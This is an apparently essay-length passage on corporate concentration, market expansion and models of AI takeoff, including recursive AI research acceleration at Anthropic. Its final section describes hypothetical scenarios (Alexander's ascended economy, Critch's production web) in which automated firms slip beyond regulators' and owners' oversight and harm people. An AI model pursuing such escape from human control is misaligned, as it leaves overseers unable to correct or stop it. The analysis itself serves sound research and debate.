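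The three together cast about 25 percent of the votes at S&P 500 companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020). Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* puts their ownership of the whole American market at roughly 20 percent, which would also give them 25 percent of the votes cast if a fifth of all shares went unvoted. So Welch's claim is wrong for one of these companies alone but fairly close for all three, provided they vote together.

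### What index funds do with their votes

Most board elections have no challenger. The existing board nominates the candidates, and shareholders can do little except approve them or withhold their votes. According to Georgeson's *2025 investor voting report*, directors received 95.3 percent support on average in 2025, and the Big Three managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) backed about 96 percent of executive pay proposals at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad American index. Semafor reports that when challengers did run, Vanguard voted for 8.6 percent of them, State Street for 11 percent and BlackRock for 14 percent.

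The ten largest American fund managers also side with company management more than the next forty do, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). Morningstar calls this gap the opposite of coordinated activity. It is good evidence that the fifty don't act as one, but it reveals little about whether the Big Three do, since they could vote alike without discussing it.

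Index fund managers have little reason to challenge the companies whose shares they hold. Suppose a manager's clients own 9 percent of a company, and the manager finds a way to make the company worth $1 billion more. The clients gain $90 million. At a yearly fee of 0.1 percent, the manager gains $90,000 a year, and rival funds that hold the same shares benefit without doing anything. Managers may also want to run the company's pension plan, which gives them another reason not to challenge it. Harvard Magazine describes the work of the law professor Lucian Bebchuk, who argues that index funds often vote against their own investors' financial interests.

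The Big Three's votes can still matter a lot. In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board because the Big Three supported some of its candidates. The Big Three have since become more cautious. Average support among fund managers for shareholder resolutions on environmental and social matters fell from 18.8 percent in 2023 to 11.6 percent in 2025. Weil's *The Big Three & ESG* reports that all three have dropped board diversity from their voting policies for 2026 and ask companies for less information on sustainability. These changes followed years of attacks from Republican politicians, so the managers seem rather sensitive to government.

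For now, the Big Three mostly leave power with the executives who already have it. That could change quickly if the Big Three decided to use their votes, and no one could predict the change from the ownership figures.

### The 147 companies

*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that control is concentrated. The paper identifies 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database, defined as companies with stakes of at least 10 percent in firms in more than one country. It then traces all of these corporations' owners and holdings. The resulting network contains about 600,000 companies and people, connected by a million ownership links.

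Control can pass along such links undiminished while ownership shrinks. If a family owns 60 percent of company A, and A owns 60 percent of company B, the family is entitled to only 36 percent of B's profits. But it has a majority at A, and A has a majority at B, so the family controls B completely. After three more such links, its share of the profits would be below 8 percent, but its control would still be complete. Vitali and colleagues used this majority rule to add up the revenue that each shareholder controlled, directly or through other companies. Some companies own shares in each other in circles, so a simple sum would count the same revenue many times. They designed an algorithm to prevent this.

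"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders had 80 percent of the control over transnational corporations' revenue. Of these, 147 companies had nearly 40 percent of the total control. They belonged to a core of about 1,300 firms that together owned about three-quarters of one another's shares. Most of the 147 were banks, insurers and fund managers. Walmart had no control on this measure, despite its very large revenue, because it owned no shares in other transnationals. The Walton family's holding company ranked fifteenth by control.

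People often exaggerate these results. The 40 percent is a share of the revenue of transnational corporations, not of the world economy. *Corporate power and global value chains* describes all 737 as the core, although most of them were outside it.

The result does not depend much on the majority rule. Under two other methods of inferring control from ownership, the number of shareholders who held 80 percent of the control was 763 and 648. But all three methods count the shares a fund manager holds for clients as the manager's own, so they measure how much influence a shareholder could have if it tried. Vitali and colleagues accept that scholars disagree about whether financial institutions use this influence, and that nobody had shown the core acting as a bloc.

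A high place in their ranking gave a firm little protection. Lehman Brothers, ranked thirty-fourth, went bankrupt in September 2008, and Merrill Lynch, ranked tenth, agreed to a rescue by Bank of America the same month. The American government did much to decide which large financial firms survived that year.

A controlling core can form without any deliberate strategy, as it did in the model in *Spontaneous centralization of control in a network of company ownerships* (Krause, Peixoto and Bornholdt, 2013), where companies keep adjusting their shareholdings. Scattered ownership may even encourage such a core. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (Glattfelder and Battiston, 2009) compared stock markets in 48 countries and found that where control of each company was more widely spread, control of the whole market was more concentrated. A likely reason is that a family with a majority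 stake usually has it in only one or two companies, while a fund that owns 5 percent of every company can be among the largest shareholders in all of them if there are no such families.

### Newer measurements

A majority rule gives no weight to a shareholder with 40 percent of a company, even if every other holding is small. Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, tried to correct this with 2016 data on 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders. Their method repeatedly adds a company's shareholders to a coalition in random order until it has more than half the votes, and each time it counts the shareholder whose votes take it past half as the controller. In a company with holders of 40, 30 and 30 percent, each is the controller a third of the time, so they have equal power. If one of the 30 percent holders also controls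 the other, it has 60 percent of the votes and is always the controller.

Measured this way, governments control more of the corporate world than earlier work had suggested, and financial institutions control less. Random coalitions aren't very realistic, since index funds usually side with management, but the result is still a useful correction to the idea that banks run the world.

Comparing the two studies can't show whether control has become more concentrated since 2007, because they used different methods and covered different companies. Mizuno and colleagues cite work by Emiliano Brancaccio and others that does compare years and reports growing centralisation. But researchers have not settled on a single measure. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing measures into six families, which rest on different ideas of what power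 is.

*Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, looks more closely at two Italian companies, the bank UniCredit and the electricity producer Enel. It finds that small stakes can bring substantial power over them, and that much of this power passes through a few closely connected financial firms. This analysis seems to leave out government power that doesn't depend on owning shares. In 2025 the Italian government used its legal powers over strategic industries to attach conditions to UniCredit's bid for a rival, Banco BPM, and UniCredit withdrew the bid.

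### How companies end

Welch is right that corporations don't die of old age, but many don't last long. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 in *The mortality of companies* (2015). A company's risk of disappearing in a given year was about the same whatever its age, and half of any group of companies had disappeared after roughly ten years.

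At that rate, only about 30 companies in a thousand would remain after fifty years, and one after a century. This probably underestimates how long the oldest firms survive. Daepp and colleagues point out that their formula predicts no company anywhere should reach 200 years old, yet several have. Start-ups may survive longer than they used to, since *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) finds that American firms founded after the Second World War disappeared faster than those founded since 1994.

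The 2015 study counted a company as having disappeared when it stopped reporting sales. In 45 percent of cases, the company had merged or been bought, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for only 8 percent. A takeover ends one company but enlarges another, so nearly half of these disappearances are what Welch's scenario requires. The number of companies listed on American stock markets has also fallen by about half since the late 1990s, partly through mergers, although many businesses now stay private. The death rate shows that any particular giant is likely to lose its independence eventually, but fewer and larger companies could still replace those that disappear.

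### Firms grow more slowly as they get bigger

One company could end up with everything only if it kept growing faster than the economy around it. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2021) examines whether companies do this, using the accounts of 31,553 companies on American markets and 3,160 in China.

In the American data, a company's net income rises with its assets raised to the power 0.85. If its assets double, its income therefore rises by only about 80 percent, and it has proportionally less to invest. Its debts rise in step with its assets, so its growth follows

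dA/dt = c·A^0.85

where A is its assets and c is a constant. This is the growth equation with B at −0.15, so the percentage growth rate falls as the company gets bigger. In the fitted curve, a typical company's assets grow by about 12 percent a year once it has been growing for fifty years, and by 6 percent after a hundred.

Larger cities, by contrast, produce more income per person, and in West's theory they have a B above zero, which would lead to a finite-time singularity if nothing intervened. The stock market as a whole grows exponentially, with B at zero. Zhang and colleagues think the market sustains this growth because young, fast-growing firms constantly replace older ones.

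These results are evidence against a typical company taking over its market, but a corporate singularity in the ownership sense needs only one atypical company. Apple, for example, has grown well above the curve. Zhang and colleagues also found no sign that companies have a maximum size, unlike mammals, which stop growing once they need all their energy to maintain themselves.

### How big the biggest are

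At the end of 2025, the ten largest companies made up about 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500. The top ten's share had been under 20 percent ten years earlier and about 27 percent at the top of the dot-com boom. This rapid rise is the best statistical evidence for Welch's argument.

Share prices reflect the profits investors expect as much as the power companies already have, and expectations for the big technology firms were very high. Even at those prices, the world's ten most valuable companies were worth roughly $25 trillion, perhaps a twentieth of all private wealth and far less than the half that Welch's milder scenario requires. Single firms have also made up a large share of the market before. The telephone company AT&T accounted for about an eighth of the American stock market's value in the early 1930s.

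Multinationals as a group are a much bigger part of the economy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that they and their foreign subsidiaries produced 28 percent of world output in 2014. *DHL Globalization Tracker* (Altman and Bastian, 2026) reports that their share is still close to its highest recorded level. But tens of thousands of multinationals compete with one another, so their combined share could rise a long way without any of them becoming dominant.

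### Trade and tariffs

For decades, growing trade was the most visible sign of the expansion that the market sense describes. Altman and Bastian estimate that about 20 percent of the value of everything produced in 2025 crossed a border, slightly below the record of 22 percent in 2008. SKEMA's *Towards the end of globalisation?* gives much higher figures, 60 percent in 2008 and 57 percent in 2024, because its measure adds exports to imports and counts a component again each time it crosses a border. On either measure, trade has not grown relative to output for about seventeen years. A wider index that also covers investment, information and travel reached a record in 2025, but it has risen slowly.

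Governments have recently tried hard to change the pattern of trade. American tariffs have reached their highest level in decades. China supplied 22 percent of American imports in 2017, 14 percent in 2024 and only 7 percent in the first five months of 2026. However, many goods the United States now buys elsewhere contain Chinese parts. When those parts are counted, China's contribution had fallen only slightly by 2024.

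The US tariff increases had little visible effect on world trade as a whole. Goods trade grew faster in the first half of 2026 than in any half-year since 2011, apart from the recovery from Covid. The United States takes only 13 percent of the world's imports, about half of those were exempt from the increases, and most other countries chose not to retaliate. The World Trade Organization's *Global Trade Outlook* (2026) estimates that 72 percent of world trade still takes place on the standard terms that the organization's members offer one another. The boom in artificial intelligence also hid some of the damage. Altman and Bastian cite an estimate that American imports would have fallen by 10 percent in 2025 without it.

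So one powerful government changed where its goods came from within months, but had much less effect on who did the work and almost none on total world trade. The US Supreme Court also struck down many of the tariffs. We can't tell from this what would happen if most governments tried to reduce trade together, because most wanted the opposite.

### Breaking companies up

Governments have more direct power over individual firms. In 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil, which refined most of America's oil, into 34 companies. AT&T, the giant of the 1930s, gave up its local telephone business to seven regional companies in 1984 under a settlement with the government.

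The parts of a broken-up company tend to merge again. Two of the largest parts of Standard Oil became Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999. By the end of 2006, one of the seven regional telephone companies split from AT&T had bought AT&T, taken its name and absorbed three of the other six. The break-ups still achieved a good deal, because rivals and new technologies had decades to grow before the mergers.

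Courts have lately been more reluctant to break up large firms. In September 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Two months later another judge rejected the American government's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta. Both judges took new competition into account, so their restraint doesn't show that they lacked the power to act.

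Break-ups also do little about concentrated shareholdings. Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in all 34 successors, so the new competitors started with the same owners. If a court divided a company today, an index fund that held shares in it would own the same percentage of every piece. Reducing the power of the Big Three would take a different kind of law, such as one that made fund managers pass their votes on to savers. BlackRock and Vanguard already let some clients choose how to vote.

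### Polanyi on pushing back

Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944) is the best-known account of how whole societies resist markets. He argued that a market system has to treat land, labour and money as goods for sale, although nobody produces them for that purpose. Labour, for instance, is part of people's lives. If workers had only their wages to live on, a bad year could leave many of them starving. Societies therefore protect themselves. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the resistance to it a "double movement".

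Britain's Parliament helped create a national labour market in 1834 by cutting poor relief for people who could work. Over the following decades it limited working hours and let trade unions operate legally. Continental governments put tariffs on imported grain to protect their farmers. Polanyi stressed that people with very different politics supported such measures, usually in response to a particular harm and without any general plan to restrain capitalism.

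The gold standard, which fixed the value of currencies in gold, shows how markets could constrain a government. If a government spent heavily to create jobs, investors who doubted its currency exchanged it for gold and took the gold abroad. The central bank then had to raise interest rates to bring the gold back, which destroyed jobs. Each country seemed to have no choice as long as it stayed in the system. Britain left in 1931, others followed, and many of them recovered sooner than the countries that stayed.

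Angus Maddison estimates that exports of goods also fell, from 9 percent of world output in 1929 to 5.5 percent in 1950. The expansion of markets has therefore been reversed at least once. But the reversal involved a depression and a world war, and Polanyi saw fascism as one form of resistance to that expansion, so societies may be able to stop the process without being able to choose how.

Polanyi was also too confident that the self-regulating market was finished. From the 1970s, governments removed many of the controls on trade and finance that they had introduced after the war. Market expansion and resistance to it may alternate, or resistance may only delay an expansion that continues in the long run, and two centuries of history are too short a record to tell which.

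### What would show that control had been lost

The continued growth of trade or of large companies is poor evidence of lost control, because most governments want both. A fair test requires a case where people tried to stop something. If governments representing most of the world economy set a limit on companies and enforced it for ten years, but companies carried on as before, the case for lost control would be strong. It would be stronger still if companies ignored court orders to break up and no state could make them comply.

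Corporate tax comes closest to such a test. A country that raises its tax rate may lose investment to its neighbours, much as countries lost gold in Polanyi's account. The average rate worldwide fell from about 28 percent in 2000 to about 21 percent in 2020. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum of 15 percent for large multinationals, to leave them fewer places to escape to, and dozens have since put it into law. But in June 2025 the leading rich democracies agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions, after the United States threatened to retaliate. Governments seem able to act together against this kind of competition, but the exemption suggests that they often won't, although in this case the obstacle was another government.

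Companies could also win without defying anybody, by blocking laws they dislike. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared nearly 1,800 proposed policy changes in the United States with what different groups wanted. After accounting for the views of the rich and of organised interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree on most issues, so average citizens usually get what they want anyway. Stronger evidence of corporate control would be a policy that both groups wanted for many years, that large companies opposed, and that legislatures in many countries failed to pass. Even then, people would keep some power as long as companies needed them as workers, but automation could change that.

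## How models of AI takeoff compare

AI systems already do part of AI research. If they come to do all of it, each improvement in AI would supply more and better AI systems to do the research, and these would then make the next improvement. Most models of AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, start from this loop. It resembles Kremer's loop between population and ideas, which ended when richer people began to have fewer children. AI has no equivalent of that decline in births, because a lab with more computing power can run more copies of its AI. The main doubt is whether the number of AI researchers would grow fast enough to make up for discoveries getting harder.

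### The research feedback equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does on a given set of chips, and let R be the amount of research that goes into improving it. The standard assumption is

growth rate of A = c·R^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. It is usually below 1, because people who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52 percent. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, once software has doubled in efficiency, the same effort improves it only 71 percent as fast as before, because researchers made the easier discoveries first.

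As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. Now suppose that AI does all of it and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R rises in proportion to A, and

growth rate of A = a·A^(λ−β)

where a is another constant. This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with B equal to λ − β. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. The ratio has a fairly intuitive meaning. If research effort doubles and stays at the new level, software can double r times before progress falls back to its old pace.

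Suppose software is doubling every six months when AI takes over the research, and λ is 0.6. The table shows how long a doubling would take at the pace reached after a given number of years.

| Years elapsed | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.2 months |
| 3 | 3.5 months | 6 months | 9.7 months |
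| 5 | 1.8 months | 6 months | 12.2 months |

With β at 0.5, B is 0.1 and A becomes infinite in the formula after about seven years. With β at 0.75, each doubling takes about 11 percent longer than the one before. The two cases are hard to tell apart at first, since after one year software is 4.4 times as efficient in the accelerating case and 3.5 times in the slowing one. After five years, it is about 135,000 times as efficient in the accelerating case and about 116 times in the slowing one.

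Software still improves more than a hundredfold in five years in the slowing case, so a value of r below 1 is less reassuring than it seems. A value above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion, because no program can be infinitely efficient, and further ideas must become very hard to find as software approaches its limit, whatever that is.

### Estimates of r

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the density of computer chips about every two years, but by the end a doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Density still doubled about 21 times while effort doubled only about four times, which puts r at around 5. Progress didn't accelerate explosively, because people still had to do most of the research.

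The same paper's figures imply that r is only about a third for the whole American economy. A bigger market can pay for more research, but at that rate of return the extra research isn't enough to make growth accelerate. The case for an AI takeoff therefore depends on r for AI software being closer to its value for chips than to its value for the whole economy.

The estimates for AI fall in between. Davidson and Houlden's paper for the research organisation Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1. Calculating r requires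 knowing how much research went into a field and how much the software improved as a result, and the available measures of both are very imperfect.

In the example above, raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 turned an explosion into a slowdown. Estimates this rough make an explosion plausible but can't show that it is likely.

### How fast a takeoff might be

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI first became able to do all AI research. They varied how much faster software progress would become at that moment, the value of r, how far software is from its limits, and how much effort researchers waste by working in parallel. They kept the number of chips fixed, so all progress had to come from better software. They guess there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth.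 A year's worth means a year of progress at recent rates, which came from more chips as well as better software.

Readers objected that many of the inputs are guesses. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson explains that the estimate of software's limits came largely from interviewing people about how much more efficient than the brain software might become. He accepts that the real uncertainty is far wider than the simulation allowed for. More distant limits would permit a bigger explosion, so this wider uncertainty doesn't make an explosion less likely.

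METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, gave people a way to check the idea of a fast takeoff in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). It used a quantity called effective compute, which rises tenfold when a new model is as capable as an old one would have been with ten times the computing power. METR asked forecasters whether any two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a proportional increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the old pace. The outcome Davidson and Houlden consider more likely is at least that pace for up to a year.

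*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. In the first year of the example above, for instance, an observer would need very good data to tell 4.4 from 3.5.

### Chips and slow experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes chips and time. If training a model takes two months, hiring a thousand more researchers won't produce the result next week.

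How much this slows a takeoff depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power. Suppose the two count equally, labour grows tenfold, and the number of chips stays the same. Research effort then rises 3.2-fold if σ is 1, but only 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double without more chips, however many AI researchers there are.

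In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from a decade of data on four AI companies. They got about 2.6 when they counted all computing power used for research, which would make chips easy to replace with labour. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest current models, they got roughly zero. Those models keep growing, so a lab can run fewer full-scale experiments even as it buys more chips.

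Whether r is above 1 could depend on which of these assumptions a model makes. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, suppose half of the return to research depends on chips. If the number of chips never changes, only the other half of λ contributes to the feedback loop, and r falls from 1.2 to 0.6. But more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, which restores much of the loss if small experiments are informative and little of it if researchers learn mainly from very large ones.

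### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research explains perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

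Other ways of analysing the tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gives 1.4. Outsiders also can't properly check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Steady progress appears on this index as a straight line, so a steeper line is acceleration in the demanding sense. A single change of slope could still be a one-off step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, admits that anyone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that one of them was an unusually large jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops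 its own successors.)

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capability comes from chips as well as software, so doubling overall progress through software alone requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed by now is around ten times.

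Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, which is surprisingly close. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect.

Researchers also disagree about how much more labour it takes to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about five times as much and reports that another forecasting group's model implies about eight times. Anthropic's earlier estimate was around forty times. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, each doubling of labour speeds it up by 35 percent on Redwood's figure but only 14 percent on Anthropic's, which would make the loop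 much weaker.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson has since considered what METR's findings imply for each stage of the loop. He concludes that better AI adds much more research labour than he had thought. He also thinks the findings rule out the strongest version of the chip objection, that extra labour would hardly have helped, but they don't rule out a chip shortage that starts to matter later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, in which case a lab with a fixed number of chips would never discover them. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but that it "could go either way". This seems about right, given that the evidence covers one company for one year and readers can't see most of it.

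### How much of the loop has closed

The research equation assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes ways to track how close companies are to that point. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that this figure is for August and was below 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

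To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how much AI contributed to each category, and a separate copy of Claude rated it. Because Anthropic used its own product to grade its own automation, the figures could easily be too high or too low.

The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is very fast, but a share can't exceed 100 percent, so this is neither exponential nor hyperbolic growth. The share mainly measures how much human labour the loop still needs. If the 26 percent took up none of the staff's time and the rest of the work were unchanged, the same people could do only about 1.35 times as much. Most of a tenfold speed-up would have to come from the work that people and AI still do together.

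### Longer tasks and more chips

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the task length at which a model's predicted success rate is 50 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts how often a given model succeeds at tasks of each length. The time horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage. The model itself usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

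METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, though the change of tasks makes the two figures hard to compare.

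Each of these rates describes exponential growth. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one. The drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is acceleration, but METR changed its tasks in the meantime, and it had already warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. These figures don't give a value for r, because a longer horizon isn't the same as more efficient software, and labs were using far more chips by the end.

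The trend has held up well in one independent check. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in these estimates and found that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. The result would be less secure if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility the reanalysis couldn't test.

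AI seems to be improving more slowly at ordinary work than METR's trend implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of that trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time is 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. The length in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. METR's update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the tests that AI models designed for them useful. Research requires choosing what to investigate, so if AI remains weak at this, people will remain a bottleneck.

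*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI ability, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola. It then checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures had accelerated. The best fit for them was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and another two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well.

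Two straight lines suggest a single jump in pace, like the one DeLong finds around 1870. The jump coincided with a new training method, when AI was doing little of the research. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. The other three mainly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have trained their models hardest.

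The supply of chips is growing exponentially, but more slowly than it used to. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. So AI's abilities have accelerated since late 2025 without any acceleration in the supply of chips. A software loop would produce this pattern, but a better training method could too.

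### Takeoff and the expansion of markets

A software loop can run inside one company. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, add two wider loops. In the first, AI also designs better chips, and in the second, it also builds more chips and the factories that make them. The second is capital accumulation with machines in place of workers, so at that stage an AI takeoff and the expansion of markets would largely be the same process. This loop would be slower than a software loop and involve many more companies and countries, which might spread power more widely.

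Until then, the greatest practical difference between the two processes is speed. Uber was eight years old when Europe's highest court settled its legal status. Over eight years, AI software that doubled in efficiency every six months would become about 65,000 times as efficient. But governments would have only a few leading companies to deal with, and their data centres are hard to hide.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic, one of those companies, favours having the option to slow or pause development and a way to verify that others have paused too. Like Marx's mill owners, a company that paused alone would lose ground to its competitors.

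| | Expansion of markets | AI takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | World output and the stock of capital | The abilities of AI systems |
| What is reinvested | Profit, in machines, buildings and software | AI research work, and money spent on chips |
| Length of a cycle | Years to build a factory; about 23 years for world output to double | Months to develop a new model |
| Dependence on human labour | High, since growth from reinvestment fades without automation | Still substantial, but falling fast at Anthropic |
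| Physical limits | Land, energy and materials | Chips, electricity, the time experiments take, and the limits of software efficiency |
| Competing actors | Millions of firms, including tens of thousands of multinationals | A few leading AI companies and their chip suppliers |
| Means of stopping it | Regulation, taxes, tariffs and break-ups, usually over years | A verified pause or limits on chips and data centres, perhaps within months |

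## What changes when AI runs the firms

Many of the limits on companies come from the people who work in them. A company that replaced those people with AI could run a thousand copies of its best engineer and settle in a minute what now takes a week of meetings. It would also lose two of the restraints that Arbital describes, because it would have no employees who might refuse a terrible order and no managers who fear prison.

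### An economy without people

In 2016 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that run without people and gradually stop serving them. He credits Nick Land, who identified capital with AI, as an inspiration. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and its customers want to drive their children around. The company then replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software, and each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies.

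If this happened everywhere, output could grow quickly while hardly any of it reached people. The official figures might still look excellent, because national accounts count a mine's purchase of a robot as investment.

Alexander saw the main objection himself. Companies sell to people, or to other companies that sell to people, so every chain of sales should end with a human customer and every chain of ownership with a human owner. A steel company and a maker of mining robots could in principle trade only with each other forever, but nobody would have a reason to set them up that way. He thinks such a loop could still form by accident, or that purposes could drift along a very long chain. If each company serves the one above it with 99 percent accuracy and the errors compound, only about 37 percent of the original purpose survives after a hundred links. But owners who noticed they were getting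 little for their money could correct the errors, so drift becomes a serious danger only when no owner is paying attention.

Alexander was more worried about regulation. Somebody could write a ride-hailing program that takes payment in cryptocurrency and pays anyone who lends it computing power. If the police arrested the programmer, the program would keep running. Alexander thinks they would have to arrest every driver and passenger to stop it. That seems too pessimistic, since fining a few drivers would deter many others. It would be harder to stop a business that has no cars or drivers, such as online fraud.

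Alexander doubted that any of this would happen, because he expected a superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. His scenario requires AI that can run companies but improves slowly enough for those companies to spread.

### Production webs

Alexander's story doesn't fully explain why people would hand over so much. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2021 that competition would leave them little choice. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does nearly all of their work, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they negotiate faster than companies with people in them.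 With robot factories, they can eventually make everything they need. Critch calls this group a production web.

At first people benefit, because workers who lose their jobs get generous payments and goods become very cheap. The low prices make the web of companies hard to challenge in court, since American competition law focuses mainly on harm to consumers. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and board members no longer know whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web too heavily to shut it down. The web then uses up the farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen that they need.

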